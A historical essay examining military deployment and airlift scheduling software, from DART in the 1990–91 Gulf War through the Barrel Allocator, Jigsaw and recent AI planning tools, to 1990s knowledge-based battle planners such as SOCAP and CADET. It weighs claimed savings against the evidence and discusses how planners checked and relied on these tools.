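Planners could also choose from 29 ready-made searches for inconsistent records, which the developers had drawn from JOPES's standard error reports. Some looked for dates that were missing or out of order. Others found units with the same port for departure and arrival, units with more passengers than their authorised strength, or cargo that was scheduled to fly but could not go by air. Several compared the troops and cargo in an entry with standard figures for that type of unit.

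These tests were good at finding clerical errors, but none of them checked whether a unit appeared more than once, as one had in the Nifty Nugget exercise. A planner who suspected a duplicate could retrieve every entry with that unit's identification code and see them together, which was slow to do on a system built around single lines.

The editor showed the retrieved entries as rows on a calendar. Coloured blocks marked the dates at the unit's home base, the two ports and the final destination. The lines between them were blue for air, green for sea and yellow for land, and turned red if the type of transport was missing or made no sense. A planner who learned that a port would open three days late could shift the dates of every retrieved entry with one command. A map drew the same movements as straight lines between places and showed how many passed through each place. Planners could not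 edit the plan on the map, and a bug left places there after someone had deleted them from the plan.

The developers' target was that a staff in a crisis should be able to edit and refine a medium-sized database, with about 7,000 movement requirements over 30 days, within six hours. One person would have about three seconds per entry. The system was supposed to support at least six simultaneous users, and if six people shared the job, each would have about 18 seconds per entry. Nobody can check a battalion's cargo, dates and route that quickly. The target was realistic only if planners corrected entries in groups and relied on the searches to pick out the ones that needed attention, which meant that any entry the searches missed was likely to go unread.

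### Simulating the deployment

To test whether the available transport could support a plan, a planner needed a second file, which the developers called the "situation." It listed the aircraft and ships available each day, with their speeds and loads. It also showed each port's limits and whether the Suez and Panama canals were open. The planner then ran the plan and the situation through one of two simulations.

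The older one, RAPIDSIM, was adapted from a program that had mainly supported the Joint Staff. It took the movement requirements roughly in order of their latest acceptable arrival dates and assigned each to the ship or aircraft that would deliver it soonest. The other, the Prototype Feasibility Estimator (PFE), came out of the new research programme. It worked through the deployment one day at a time, using fixed rules to dispatch aircraft and ships.

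One such rule determined when a ship should stop waiting for more cargo. The planner set a minimum load, for example 75 percent. For the first couple of days the ship sailed only if it was at least 98 percent full, and for the next two only if it was at least 75 percent. The threshold then fell to 37.5 percent, 25 percent and 10 percent. After ten days the ship left with whatever it had aboard. A planner who disagreed with the rule could still work out why a ship had left half empty.

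### An illustration: six days or eight

To take an invented example, suppose a force has 12,000 tons of cargo to move and the ships can land 2,000 tons a day. If all the cargo is ready and sailing time is ignored, landing it takes six days.

Now suppose the arrival port can clear only 1,500 tons a day. At the end of the first day, 500 tons are still on the dock. By the end of the sixth day the ships have landed everything, but the port has cleared only 9,000 tons. The remaining 3,000 take two more days, so the move takes eight days. Adding ships would only make the pile on the dock grow faster. Sending 500 tons a day through a second port would bring the move back to six days.

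If the commander needs the cargo by the seventh day, the plan is feasible on the first calculation and infeasible on the second. In the 1992 version of DART, the result could depend on which simulation the planner chose. RAPIDSIM had no setting for the tonnage a port could clear in a day. It could limit aircraft landings or add a fixed delay, so a planner had to convert the port's limit into a delay to get the right answer. PFE used a daily tonnage limit, and DART could graph a port's workload against its capacity, but PFE ignored port settings the planner entered through the map.

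The developers left other problems in the settings. A new type of aircraft started with a default speed of 20 knots, the same as a ship's. The field for average daily flying time apparently accepted more than 24 hours. Berliner and colleagues described DART's use of several ship settings as "uncertain." A simulation might still have run and produced a tidy graph despite these problems, and a reviewer who looked only at the graph would have missed them.

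DART's graphs made some problems easy to find. The standard display had three charts of cumulative deliveries and a fourth that plotted each movement requirement as a dot by its deadline and predicted arrival. A diagonal line marked arrival exactly on the deadline. A planner could click on a dot far from the line to see what the cargo was, then go back to the editor to look for the cause.

The second design target was for a crisis staff to analyse three courses of action within two hours. The developers wrote that planners now waited minutes for results that had once taken days, but neither Matthews and Holt nor Stucker and Kameny report how long it took to analyse three courses of action during the war. USTRANSCOM also hurried another new program, the Flow and Analysis System, into service during the same deployment. It estimated transport needs and arrival dates within two to four hours.

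### Who could change the plan

Planners edited the plan themselves in DART's editor, the only part of the system that could change it. The simulations worked on a copy. PFE could write a file of recommended changes, but these had no effect until a planner loaded the file through the editor. DART was therefore a decision support system, meaning that it proposed or evaluated options that a person could accept or reject.

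Much still depended on the planners' judgement. After running PFE, a planner could select the late units and use a command to change their latest acceptable arrival dates to the dates the simulation had found feasible, so that the units counted as on time. This was sensible if the supported commander had agreed to wait. If he had not, the delay remained, but anyone who opened the plan later would see only units meeting their deadlines.

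The change history gave a reviewer some chance of catching this. It listed each change with a number, a time and a description, and users could undo changes back to any point until someone made them permanent. It did not show who had made each change, so on a large staff a reviewer might have to ask colleagues. Planners could also save a simulation's inputs and results together, which let them return to an earlier version or compare two runs, but they had to remember to do it.

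Planners could undo changes in DART, but once they had sent data back to JOPES, undoing a change on the workstation did not affect the JOPES copy. This mattered in Europe, where staff who feared overwriting good records were already entering each correction twice.

By 1992 DART could export only the changed records, which reduced the risk of overwriting other people's records. It is unclear whether the November prototype could do that. Typing everything twice was slow and gave people another chance to make mistakes, but it was a reasonable precaution. The staff relied on DART, with good reason, to flag bad entries, but not to put the corrections into the shared database.

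### How much of DART was AI

Most of what DART did was conventional computing, although it came from an AI research programme and its developers used Lisp, a programming language popular in AI laboratories.

| Part of DART | Technique | State in December 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing and searching the database | Commercial database software | Working |
| Finding inconsistent entries | Fixed logical tests | Working |
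| Calendar, maps and graphs | Interactive graphics | Working |
| RAPIDSIM | Transport simulation | Working |
| PFE | Transport simulation with dispatching rules | Working |
| Building a database from a list of major forces | Automated plan generation | Not yet integrated |

The missing plan generator would have been the part closest to the researchers' work. A human planner would have entered a deployment schedule for the major forces, and the generator would have used standard data on each type of unit to write the thousands of entries beneath them. Two years after DART went to Europe, planners still built new databases largely by copying entries from old ones.

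Descriptions of DART from inside the programme are more favourable. Tate attributes the system to advanced planning techniques and representations from the research community. BBN says it helped planners to generate transport plans rapidly and to evaluate and modify them. Stucker and Kameny write that DARPA and the Air Force's research centre at Rome assembled it from off-the-shelf hardware and software to show USTRANSCOM what current computer technology could do for deployment planning. Matthews and Holt add that it included parts of a version of JOPES that had not yet been released.

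Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. In 1990 many people would have counted a program that applied expert rules, and the dispatching rules in PFE could qualify. Researchers used to building prototypes in Lisp may also have been able to deliver a working tool faster than the usual military contractors. But the functions that wartime users singled out, such as finding bad data and keeping backups, did not require AI.

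### Why planners adopted it

DART reached its users within weeks of USTRANSCOM stating its needs, whereas JOPES had been promised for years before it arrived. That November, USTRANSCOM sent three teams to European Command, one of them to help the staff use DART.

Users could also get DART changed. The developers held twelve formal progress reviews between 10 January and 17 October 1991. The first four took place by 21 February, about one a fortnight during the air war. From February, users could file incident reports and propose changes, which the programme's managers evaluated. Berliner and colleagues wrote that only planners doing their actual jobs could determine whether DART had met its objective.

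That approach suited the way planning staffs worked. In February 1992 a team interviewed 14 people with planning experience, most of them from USTRANSCOM, for a training project. The team had expected to organise the interviews around the official JOPES procedures. But Thacker, Bareiss and Schank (1992) report in *Story-Based Teaching (SBT)/DART Integration Prototype* that those procedures had been largely invisible to the planners during Desert Shield and had little effect on their daily work. A tool designed from the official manual alone would have been built around a job that most of them did not recognise.

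Trying DART was also fairly safe. It ran alongside JOPES and worked on a copy of its data, so a staff that disliked the results could ignore them and carry on as before.

Staff at both USTRANSCOM and European Command told Stucker and Kameny that one of DART's main benefits was that it found missing or inconsistent data. According to Matthews and Holt, USTRANSCOM was pleased enough with DART that it planned to use it to bring the forces home and to offer it to the other major commands. Over the next two years, planners used DART in exercises, in crises and at conferences held to correct deployment databases. This is good evidence that people found it useful, but nearly all of it comes from the organisations that built or sponsored DART, or from planners who had help at hand. It gives little indication of how a new planner coped alone. Thacker and colleagues noted that planners changed jobs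 so quickly that training them was a constant challenge, and DART did not solve that problem.

### The claim that DART repaid 30 years of research

People often credit Victor Reis, who directed DARPA around the time of the war, with saying that DART had repaid 30 years of AI funding. A version of the claim was in print by 1996, in Tate's preface to a collection of papers from the research programme. Tate attributed it to a US Department of Commerce report of August 1994, *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*. In Tate's account, the use of DART in the Gulf War paid back everything the US government had invested in AI and knowledge-based systems over a 30-year period.

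Tate was summarising someone else's conclusion and gave no figure for the investment or the savings. He was also writing on behalf of the programme that had produced DART, and his own university took part in it. The Commerce Department's version and the one credited to Reis both give the 30-year figure, but they may share a source, so they can't be counted as two independent estimates.

A proper accounting would require specifying whether the spending on AI was DARPA's or the whole government's, then estimating what the deployment would have cost without DART. That estimate is difficult because DART arrived in Europe along with better data, more experienced staff and several weeks to plan. The first deployment cannot serve as a comparison because it was hurried.

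The wartime accounts offer only limited support for the claim. Stucker and Kameny found DART useful at both commands for tracking how many ships the second deployment needed and for making daily backups of parts of the deployment database. The only other benefit they report is finding bad data. Matthews and Holt call DART a success and write that European Command used it to develop courses of action as well as to edit the database. Neither account estimates the dollar value of these benefits.

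Any large saving most likely came from the ship counts. USTRANSCOM was chartering commercial ships, so a planner who showed that the force needed fewer of them might have saved a great deal of money. To support the claim that DART saved this money, someone would have to identify the charters it made unnecessary. The planners' cargo estimates were also inexact, even in this second deployment.

DART may well have saved more than it cost to build, but the 30-year claim is much harder to establish and needs far stronger evidence than Tate offers. Even a proven saving of that size would be hard to credit to AI research alone, because much of DART was commercial database software and a transport simulation that the Joint Staff already had.

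## Airlift and tanker scheduling software in daily use

Planners used DART in crises, exercises and conferences, whereas airlift schedulers assign real aircraft every day and soon learn whether the cargo arrived. They could therefore judge their software by a steady supply of results, which the planners of August 1990 lacked. The results could mislead them, though, because a load can arrive late under a good schedule if an engine fails.

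### ADANS and the Gulf War airlift

In the late 1980s Military Airlift Command had several scheduling programs, but its staff still did much of the work by hand. When a unit asked for a special flight, one office checked whether the cargo suited the aircraft and whether airfield restrictions and diplomatic clearances allowed the trip. A second office checked again for errors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre in Tennessee, was helping the command build the Airlift Deployment Analysis System (ADANS). One aim was to make it easier for staff to move from peacetime to wartime work. General Johnson later wanted people to use JOPES every day for the same reason.

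Iraq invaded Kuwait while that work was under way. Oak Ridge and the command had a set of tools in use within three months, according to *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift*. If the three months began with the airlift, ADANS came into use in early November, about the same time as DART.

ADANS combined the list of passengers and cargo with data on aircraft, airfields and routes, and its algorithms used these to produce missions. Each mission took an aircraft from its home base to a loading point, through one or more airfields to the Gulf, and back. Schedulers could analyse the missions before sending them to the command's worldwide control system. A typical mission took three days, visited seven or more airfields and cost $280,000. During Desert Storm the command flew more than 100 missions a day at a total cost of about $28 million, so a schedule that was 1 percent cheaper would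 have saved about $280,000 a day.

*Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* reports that by August 1991 the airlift that ADANS supported had carried over 966,000 people and 774,000 tons of cargo into or out of the Gulf region. Those totals do not show how much less the command would have moved with its older programs.

The aircraft also ran far behind schedule. Lund, Berg and Replogle, in *An Assessment of Strategic Airlift Operational Efficiency*, found that the average mission was delayed by 10.5 hours, mostly because of maintenance and supply problems. The command had no base in the theatre where fresh crews could take over, and that alone could explain a 20 to 25 percent shortfall in the airlift's performance. A scheduler who compared planned and actual arrivals would mainly have seen the effects of tired crews and broken aircraft.

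Software caused some of the trouble too, because automated data processing often could not keep up with changes in what Central Command wanted moved. Lund and colleagues recommended more flexible planning tools and lower expectations of optimal performance.

### How the Barrel Allocator fills a schedule

At the Illinois control centre of Air Mobility Command (Military Airlift Command until 1992), officers known as barrel masters allotted aircraft and crews to missions. According to *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling*, from Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, they routinely missed chances to use their aircraft better because the problem was so large and they had so little time. The institute's researchers built them a program called the Barrel Allocator. Tests on records of past missions suggested that it could substantially reduce non-productive flying, for instance by combining missions so that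 an aircraft did not fly home empty.

The researchers expected any schedule to change soon after it was made. Smith and Lassila (1994), in *Toward the Development of Flexible Mixed-Initiative Scheduling Tools*, had already argued that scheduling tools should suit people who spend their time reacting to events. Kramer and Smith (2002), in *Optimizing for Change*, added that even an "optimal" schedule is of little use to people who cannot understand it.

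*Task Swapping for Schedule Improvement* (Kramer and Smith, 2004) describes how the program assigns missions to air wings. Each mission has a priority, an earliest pickup time, a latest delivery time, and pickup and delivery locations. Each wing has a home base and a fixed number of aircraft. The program takes the missions in order of priority and gives each one to a wing that has an aircraft free for the whole trip, including the flights from its base to the pickup point and home again. It lists missions that do not fit as "unassignable".

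This method is quick but can waste aircraft. Suppose a high-priority mission could fly any day this week, and the program gives it the only aircraft free on Tuesday. A low-priority mission that must fly on Tuesday then goes on the unassignable list, although both could fly if the program scheduled the first for Wednesday.

Kramer and Smith's task-swapping procedure tries to make room for missions left out of the schedule. For each one, it finds the times when a suitable wing has no aircraft to spare, removes one scheduled mission from each of those times and inserts the omitted mission. Then it tries to fit the removed missions in elsewhere, moving others if necessary. If it cannot place them all, it restores the previous schedule. A low-priority mission can therefore move a more important one to another time or wing, but cannot push it out of the schedule.

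The procedure needs a rule for choosing which mission to remove. The best rule in the original tests removed the mission with the most slack, meaning the one whose flying time filled the smallest share of its permitted window. Over 100 test problems, the procedure scheduled an average of 42 percent of the initially excluded missions with this rule. With a more elaborate rule, based on how much of each mission's window was already congested, it scheduled 38 percent and took almost three times as long.

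Kramer and Smith built the test problems from a tutorial data set by randomly removing aircraft, up to half of them in the hardest cases. Swapping found room for 42 percent of the missions that the first schedule had left out. That is good evidence that swapping works better than stopping at the first schedule, but it does not predict the gain in an ordinary week. More than half of the excluded missions still stayed out, and somebody had to decide what to do about them.

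*Mixed-Initiative Resource Management* (Becker and Smith, 2000) describes how the program could produce and compare ways of relaxing the limits for those missions, such as accepting a later delivery. The barrel master could run the program automatically or have it propose options and choose among them. This was mixed-initiative planning, in which person and program each make and revise parts of the same plan. The screens showed current commitments by mission, by aircraft and on a map.

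When an urgent mission came in, the program could rework part of the schedule and leave most of the rest alone. This mattered because, as Smith, Becker and Kramer (2004) explain in *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources*, once the centre has told a wing what to fly, the benefit of a better schedule has to outweigh the disruption of changing it. The search marked missions as "protected" only to avoid moving the same mission twice, so a planner who wanted to hold a mission in place because its crew had already begun preparing needed another way to do it.

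### A long wait for daily use

The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute expected the Barrel Allocator to enter operational use in August 1999. Becker and Smith moved the date to early 2000. An experimental airlift version became part of the command's planning system in September 2000, and the developers scheduled a tanker version for May 2003. In November 2005, Kramer and Smith wrote in *The AMC Scheduling Problem* that the tool was "currently transitioning into daily operations." In 2008, Wilkins, Smith and colleagues wrote in *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* that a scheduling tool, apparently the same one, was still on its way into use at the same centre.

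Some of this delay may be due to new versions, since a program can be in use for airlift while its tanker module is on trial. Even so, the dates show that a good result on historical data and a favourable review by the command's own staff did not quickly lead to routine reliance on the software.

Interviews at the control centre in 2011 suggest one reason allocation was hard to automate. In Second Line of Defense's *The Tanker Airlift Control Center (TACC)* (2011), Major Bonner explains that the centre could order active-duty units to fly but had to ask the National Guard and the Reserve for volunteers. Most of their members had civilian jobs, so the centre was unlikely to find volunteers for a mission that came up three days ahead. A program that gives each wing a fixed number of aircraft doesn't account for whether reserve crews will agree to fly. When demand far exceeded supply, Bonner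 took the shortfall to the commanders, who could ask for more volunteers or cancel training flights to free aircraft.

When the forecast showed too few aircraft, Major Fuller, who planned missions to Central Asia, told customers about the shortage and gave them a new date, perhaps seven days later than they had asked for.

By July 2020 the command was using newer allocation software. Air Force Reserve Command credits it with saving planners an estimated 300 hours a month, roughly the working time of two people, and calls it the "sole data source for allocation decisions." The software is probably Magellan, which ExecutiveGov's *Air Mobility Command Releases Update for Mobility Allocation System* describes as showing where aircraft are and which crews are available. It replaced several manual processes, and a later update synchronised crew and aircraft data automatically. Much of its value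 seems to come from giving everyone the same facts, which had been difficult with JOPES in 1990.

### Jigsaw and the whiteboard in Qatar

Jigsaw was in daily use far sooner. Before that, air operations centre staff at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar planned refuelling flights with magnets and marker pens on a whiteboard. They had to match tankers with the aircraft that needed fuel, called receivers, so that each pair met at the right time and the tanker had enough fuel. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, this took five or six people at least eight hours a day.

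The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, helped develop a digital replacement called Jigsaw. It arrived in March 2017 and put the plan on a pair of touch screens. One or two people could then finish the job in two or three hours, which cut the daily work from at least 40 person-hours to between 2 and 6.

In the original version of Jigsaw, planners evidently still chose the pairings themselves and relied on the program to store and check them. They could reject a pairing by changing it on the screen. Federal News Network describes automatic planning as a later feature, which an Air Force official hoped would increase the fuel savings as much as fivefold.

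The estimates of fuel saved vary widely:

| Source | Saving |
|---|---|
| Commander's early estimate | 350,000 pounds a week |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 400,000–500,000 pounds, or $750,000–$1 million, a week |
| Federal News Network | About 200,000 gallons a week |
| Air Force statement, 2021 | More than $500 million since 2017 |

General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the air forces in the region, gave the first figure to Breaking Defense. The last figure is from *Kessel Run delivers JIGSAW to NATO forces*, by the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, which developed the software.

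Jet fuel weighs about 6.7 pounds a gallon, so 200,000 gallons weighs about 1.3 million pounds, nearly three times the top of the magazine's range. Savings may have grown as planners learned to use the tool. But $1 million a week from March 2017 to September 2021 comes to only about $235 million. The larger total is possible if the savings rose early and the Air Force kept using the magazine's implied price of about $13 a gallon. That price is several times what jet fuel normally cost, so it presumably includes the cost of flying the tankers.

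The air war against Islamic State was also winding down during those years, and fewer strike flights need less fuel regardless of how they are planned. A fair test would have two teams plan the same day's requests, one with Jigsaw and one with the whiteboard. The labour saving is easier to believe because a commander can count how many people the planning takes.

Jigsaw spread quickly, and staff at Al Udeid came to use it for every refuelling mission the centre ran. NATO Innovation Hub's *Tanker Planning* describes a demonstration during an exercise in autumn 2019, two weeks after the first discussion, and a trial on a refuelling course in February 2020. NATO units in Italy and Spain evaluated it in September 2021.

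Lieutenant Colonel Jonathan Clow, who handled Jigsaw's sale to NATO, told ExecutiveGov that it made planning 800 percent faster with half the people and half the time. The two speed figures can't describe the same comparison, since a job done in half the time is only 100 percent faster. He also described users saying "I trust this" because the program worked the way they thought about the task. He had an interest in the sale, but his explanation is plausible, because a planner who had used the whiteboard could judge a pairing on the screen the same way she always had.

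### An override with two tankers

An invented case shows what such a planner can miss. Tanker A can offload 100,000 pounds of fuel and is on station from 9:30 to 12:00. Tanker B can offload 60,000 pounds and is on station from 10:00 to 13:30. Four fighters need a total of 40,000 pounds at 10:00, a bomber needs 60,000 at 11:00, and a surveillance aircraft needs 50,000 at 12:30.

A scheduling program would send the surveillance aircraft to tanker B, because tanker A will have left by 12:30. That leaves B with only 10,000 pounds of fuel to spare, so the program would send the fighters and the bomber to A, where they would use all of its fuel.

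The planner then notices that B's orbit is nearer the bomber's route and moves the bomber there to save twenty minutes of flying.

| Request | Program's schedule | After the override |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters, 10:00, 40,000 lb | Tanker A | Tanker A |
| Bomber, 11:00, 60,000 lb | Tanker A | Tanker B |
| Surveillance aircraft, 12:30, 50,000 lb | Tanker B | No fuel available |

At 11:00 the change works, because tanker B is in the right place with exactly the fuel the bomber needs. At noon tanker A goes home with 60,000 pounds of fuel unused, and at 12:30 the surveillance aircraft meets an empty tanker.

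If the program rechecks the whole schedule as soon as the planner moves the bomber, it lists the surveillance aircraft's request as having no tanker. The planner can then undo the change or ask the surveillance crew to refuel from tanker A at 11:45. If the program checks only the new pairing, or the planner arranges the change by telephone, the problem may go unnoticed until tanker A has left.

The planner might still be right to override the program. If a storm lies between the bomber and A, and the program has no weather data, the bomber should go to B and the surveillance aircraft should refuel early. A program that allows this change and shows the consequence is more useful than one that blocks it.

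Wilkins and colleagues found the same kind of problem in Air Mobility Command's airlift. Flight managers looked after individual missions, had too much data to watch, and tended to fix a problem without seeing how the fix affected other flights. The researchers built a prototype, the Flight Manager Assistant, to watch for trouble and work out how a change to one mission would affect the rest. It also gave the planning and execution offices a structured way to agree on changes.

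### What planners went on checking

The staff who ran the missions were still checking plans in 2011. Colonel Mintzlaff, who worked on that side of the control centre, told Second Line of Defense that plans "fall apart for various reasons," such as bad weather or a sick crew member. Sometimes his staff found that a crew would run out of permitted duty hours or that the diplomatic clearances were inadequate. He was speaking of plans in general, whether people or software had produced them. The check worked because people who had not made the plan examined it shortly before they had to carry it out, much as the telephone calls to units had worked in 1990.

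Allocation software encourages a narrower kind of checking. The command was handling hundreds of missions a week, and the Barrel Allocator separated those it could assign from those it could not. A busy barrel master had good reason to concentrate on the second group. This is a sensible use of time if the data are correct, but if they are wrong, a mission with an unavailable crew may go unnoticed among the successful assignments.

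Daily feedback should help correct such errors, but it is noisy. In an undated project summary, USTRANSCOM stated that the command flew an average of 108,576 missions a year and that over 90 percent did not go as planned. USTRANSCOM was arguing for a new scheduling system, GMS, and it is unclear how large a change had to be to count. Even so, when most missions deviate from the schedule, a late arrival is weak evidence of a bad schedule unless someone records the cause. USTRANSCOM also projected that GMS would "improve execution by 75%," but did not explain what that would mean for an individual mission.

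Missed savings are even harder to notice. A barrel master who sends an aircraft home empty sees that the mission worked, and would learn of a better combination of missions only if someone ran the alternative schedule.

The units waiting for cargo showed their trust in deliveries by how much they ordered. Mintzlaff explained that a unit that receives one part in a week and the next in a month starts to order more than it needs, which adds to the airlift's load. He thought this had improved, with units that once ordered four or five of something now ordering two. This was his impression and not a count, but it is evidence of reliance, because a unit that orders fewer spares will suffer if a delivery fails. He wanted deliveries to be predictable, even if they were slow, so people could plan around them.

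### Planning without the program

The control centre's best-documented fallback was for people who knew the airfields to talk to each other. When a volcanic eruption disrupted European flights in 2010, General Robert Allardice's staff had to send supplies for Afghanistan through other bases. Some of these bases normally handled two or three aircraft a day and suddenly had to take ten or twelve, so the staff moved people there from Germany. When the ash got worse a week later, they sent the flights the other way round the world, across the Pacific.

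Allardice held a daily conference over a classified network. It connected 134 sites during the crises of March 2011, when the military needed aircraft for both Libya and the Japanese earthquake. He said that the participants could settle a problem in about 30 seconds, and that everyone listening spent the next day acting on what they had heard. The staff used computers throughout, but they could change the whole pattern of flights when the assumptions behind it failed.

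Lost skills are a greater concern in Qatar. Five or six people used to work out at the whiteboard each day which tanker could refuel which aircraft, which kept them in practice. Jigsaw needs only one or two planners, and those who arrived after 2017 may never have done the job without it. Tours there typically last a year or less, so the people who remembered the old method soon left. If Jigsaw failed, the centre would need at least 40 person-hours of work a day from a staff that no longer had enough people or practice.

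The reported savings in fuel and hours do not show whether this has happened. The staff could find out by occasionally planning a day's refuelling on the whiteboard, which would also show how many extra people they needed to do it that way.

One advantage of the Barrel Allocator's slow arrival was that barrel masters had to keep doing their work by other means while it was on trial. The 2020 allocation tool offers less protection because it gives a command a single source of data. This avoids arguments over whose spreadsheet is right, but if the source fails or contains an error, planners have nothing current to compare it with.

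### USTRANSCOM's newer tools

USTRANSCOM began a serious effort to analyse its data around 2018. Its chief data officer, Markus Rogers, said in DefenseScoop's *How Transcom transformed to ‘rapidly adapt as things change around the world’* that the first two years were "not really that good." The command had tried to build its own platform and run into problems with purchasing, security and priorities. It then moved to a system the Pentagon already operated.

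The results were mostly displays. For the arms shipments to Ukraine, planners used dashboards instead of the usual spreadsheets and e-mail to show European Command what would arrive, where and when. Major David Costanzo of the operations staff called predictive tools "the next step forward." Rogers wanted people to be able to see where the data came from, so that they could understand and trust it.

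Air Mobility Command's planning staff already had ARTIV, a program developed by the company DEFCON AI that proposed airlift plans. Breaking Defense (2024) describes it as a tool for planners, not for the operations centre that directs individual aircraft. ARTIV could produce recommendations for each aircraft in a format that the centre's tasking software could in principle accept, but the two were not connected. Paul Selva, speaking for the developers, said that one proposed upgrade needed much more computing and that the engineers were still working out how to keep the run time under ten minutes.

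Because the two systems were not connected, someone had to copy recommendations from one to the other, as staff had copied corrections from DART to JOPES. Copying takes time and can introduce typing errors, but it gives a person a reason to look at each recommendation before an aircraft moves. If the command connects the systems, it will have to provide that review some other way. The operations centre had meanwhile started its own digital project, Nightmare, which replaced telephone calls between staff with chat. Unlike the calls of 1990, a chat can leave a record that someone outside the conversation can read.

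ARTIV was still an "emerging" tool in 2025, according to Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning*, which summarises a thesis by Steven Herrill. Herrill grouped it with the Next Generation Information Technology for Mobility Readiness programme. Both use AI and language processing to combine large amounts of data and offer planners optimised courses of action. According to the summary, both ease planners' mental workload, but it gives no error rates or figures for how often planners reject a proposal.

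Marine deployment requests, at least, still go through JOPES, so an AI scheduler that works from those entries will use any wrong cargo weight or outdated date that a unit has not corrected.

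## Programs that wrote battle plans before language models

The airlift schedulers started from a list of missions that people had already chosen. From the early 1990s, Pentagon-funded researchers also built programs that proposed the tasks themselves. The developers asked experienced officers how one military task leads to others and wrote the answers as rules for the programs to apply. Officers who tested the programs accepted most of the resulting plans, but there is little sign that planning staffs routinely used any of the programs.

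### From a goal to a list of tasks

CADET, an Army battle planner from the late 1990s, had a rule for laying a minefield with artillery shells that scatter mines. The program looked for a suitable artillery unit and checked whether it was in range. If not, the program added a move to the nearest point from which the unit could fire. If the unit was short of mines or fuel, the program added a resupply. It then used the number of guns, their rate of fire and the size of the minefield to estimate how long the firing would take. Many of the added tasks had rules of their own, so one order could grow into a long list of tasks.

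Researchers call this knowledge-based planning because the program relies on stored expert rules instead of searching every possible sequence of actions. Its plans omit anything the rules don't cover, which might include flooding on the road to the firing point.

SOCAP, the System for Operations Crisis Action Planning, applied the method to whole deployments. The research institute SRI International built it on SIPE-2, a general planning program, as part of the research effort that had produced DART. *Decision Support for Transportation Planning in Joint COA Development* (Bienkowski 1996) describes five levels of planning. The user first chose a type of mission, such as a show of force. The program then turned each enemy threat into a goal, and the user and the program chose which forces would meet the threat and where. At the remaining levels, the program added the deployments, any stops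 on the way and the travel times. A second program filled in the supporting units, and DART tested the resulting deployment.

SRI demonstrated this chain in early 1992 at Central Command's Florida headquarters and at the Pentagon. Bienkowski says the demonstrations showed that the approach was feasible, but not that it was effective in operations. Critics objected that people do not plan by breaking goals down level by level, and that rules of this kind cannot express principles such as economy of force. Bienkowski replied that they were overlooking SOCAP's best features, which were that it worked out the tedious details and let a planner quickly test a change of assumption.

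JADE, the Joint Assistant for Development and Execution, built deployment databases by starting from old plans. A planner dragged a group of forces from a stored plan onto a map, and the program compared it with the new mission and flagged what needed changing. It could also build parts of a plan from goals. Reusing plans saves a lot of typing, but it can also carry over old assumptions, as happened with Central Command's uncorrected database in 1990.

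### How CADET filled in a commander's plan

CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, planned battles for an Army brigade or division. Carnegie Group, a company that BBN later owned, began work on it in 1996 with small-business research money. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) gives the fullest account, although most of the work it describes dates from the early 2000s or before.

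The commander supplied the main idea as a sketch on a map and a short written statement. Together these typically contained 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as an attack along a named route to destroy an enemy battalion. Three or four staff officers would normally spend two to eight hours working out the details, which they recorded in a synchronisation matrix, a table with time across the top and functions such as manoeuvre, intelligence and logistics down the side. CADET produced a matrix of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on an ordinary laptop. An officer then spent 5 to 30 minutes reviewing and changing it.

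The program built the plan in batches of 10 to 20 actions. For each batch, it chose the most urgent or most tightly constrained tasks, broke them down into actions, and worked out when each action could happen. It then assigned units, found routes, and estimated losses and supplies before starting the next batch. The developers combined these steps because each affects the others. For example, a unit that takes a longer road to avoid detection arrives later, and its task changes if the enemy gets there a few minutes before it.

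An invented example shows how the timing worked. One unit can start seizing a hill at any time from 06:00 to 08:00. It must start between 30 minutes and two hours before a second unit starts securing the hill, so the second unit can start between 06:30 and 10:00. If the second unit is not free until 09:00, its window shrinks to 09:00–10:00, and the first unit cannot start before 07:00.

CADET planned for the enemy in a similar way. When one friendly unit passes through another's defensive line, the two are crowded together and vulnerable to artillery. The rule for that task therefore checked for enemy guns in range and, if it found any, added an enemy bombardment to the plan. The rule for the bombardment added two friendly responses, one to locate the guns and one to fire on them. The program stopped at this third step. Kott and colleagues found that a fourth added detail but no value, because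 by then nobody could say whether the earlier steps would happen. They also acknowledged that a rule might predict a reaction that a clever enemy would recognize as foolish, which would make a large part of the plan wrong.

To estimate casualties, the developers adapted a formula by the military historian Trevor Dupuy. It takes the ratio of the two sides' strengths, adjusted for terrain and posture, and raises it to the power of 0.41. Doubling the defender's relative strength raises the attacker's estimated losses by about a third and lowers the defender's by about a quarter.

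Ground, Kott and Budd, in *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations*, report that Dupuy's original figures did not match what users expected, so the developers changed the equations until the results agreed with panels of serving and retired officers. This probably made the estimates easier to accept. But CADET's casualty figures then partly reflected officers' opinions, so the fact that another officer found them convincing was no evidence that they were right.

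CADET was more useful as a check when the answer depended on arithmetic. Officers who wanted a drone over a target continuously tended to forget that each aircraft needed time for refuelling and maintenance between flights. The program included that time, so it showed how many drones continuous coverage required.

### Plans that officers could follow

In March 1995 SRI showed SOCAP to two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group in Washington. The program now ran automatically behind another planning tool and turned objectives, such as destroying the artillery near a border, into lists of tasks. Colonel Bob Plebanek liked seeing how the tasks depended on one another. But he found the program's actions hard to track and, according to Bienkowski, was uncomfortable about giving control to a "black box." He wanted to know what criteria it used and what each alternative would cost.

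Plebanek did not oppose all automation. A low-ranking member of his staff was setting task priorities by judgement, and he hoped technology could make this more objective. SRI's team got the impression that planners would accept an automatic program if it explained its decisions in military terms and let them override the ones they disliked. The team decided to work next on explanations rather than on adding more knowledge.

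CADET's designers had similar users in mind when they chose their methods. They considered the Adversarial Planner, a program that searched for actions to defeat the enemy's countermoves, but doubted that officers would be comfortable with countermoves found by a method they might not be able to follow. They also considered using game theory to calculate the best strategy for each side, but the commander had already supplied a strategy.

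Both methods had practical drawbacks, so transparency was one of several reasons not to use them. The Adversarial Planner needed a demanding model of the battlefield and did not schedule resources, and the game-theory programs dealt mainly with movement and firing. Transparency also influenced smaller decisions. The designers had planned to use an advanced scheduling method but settled on simple rules, partly for speed and partly because users understood the results better.

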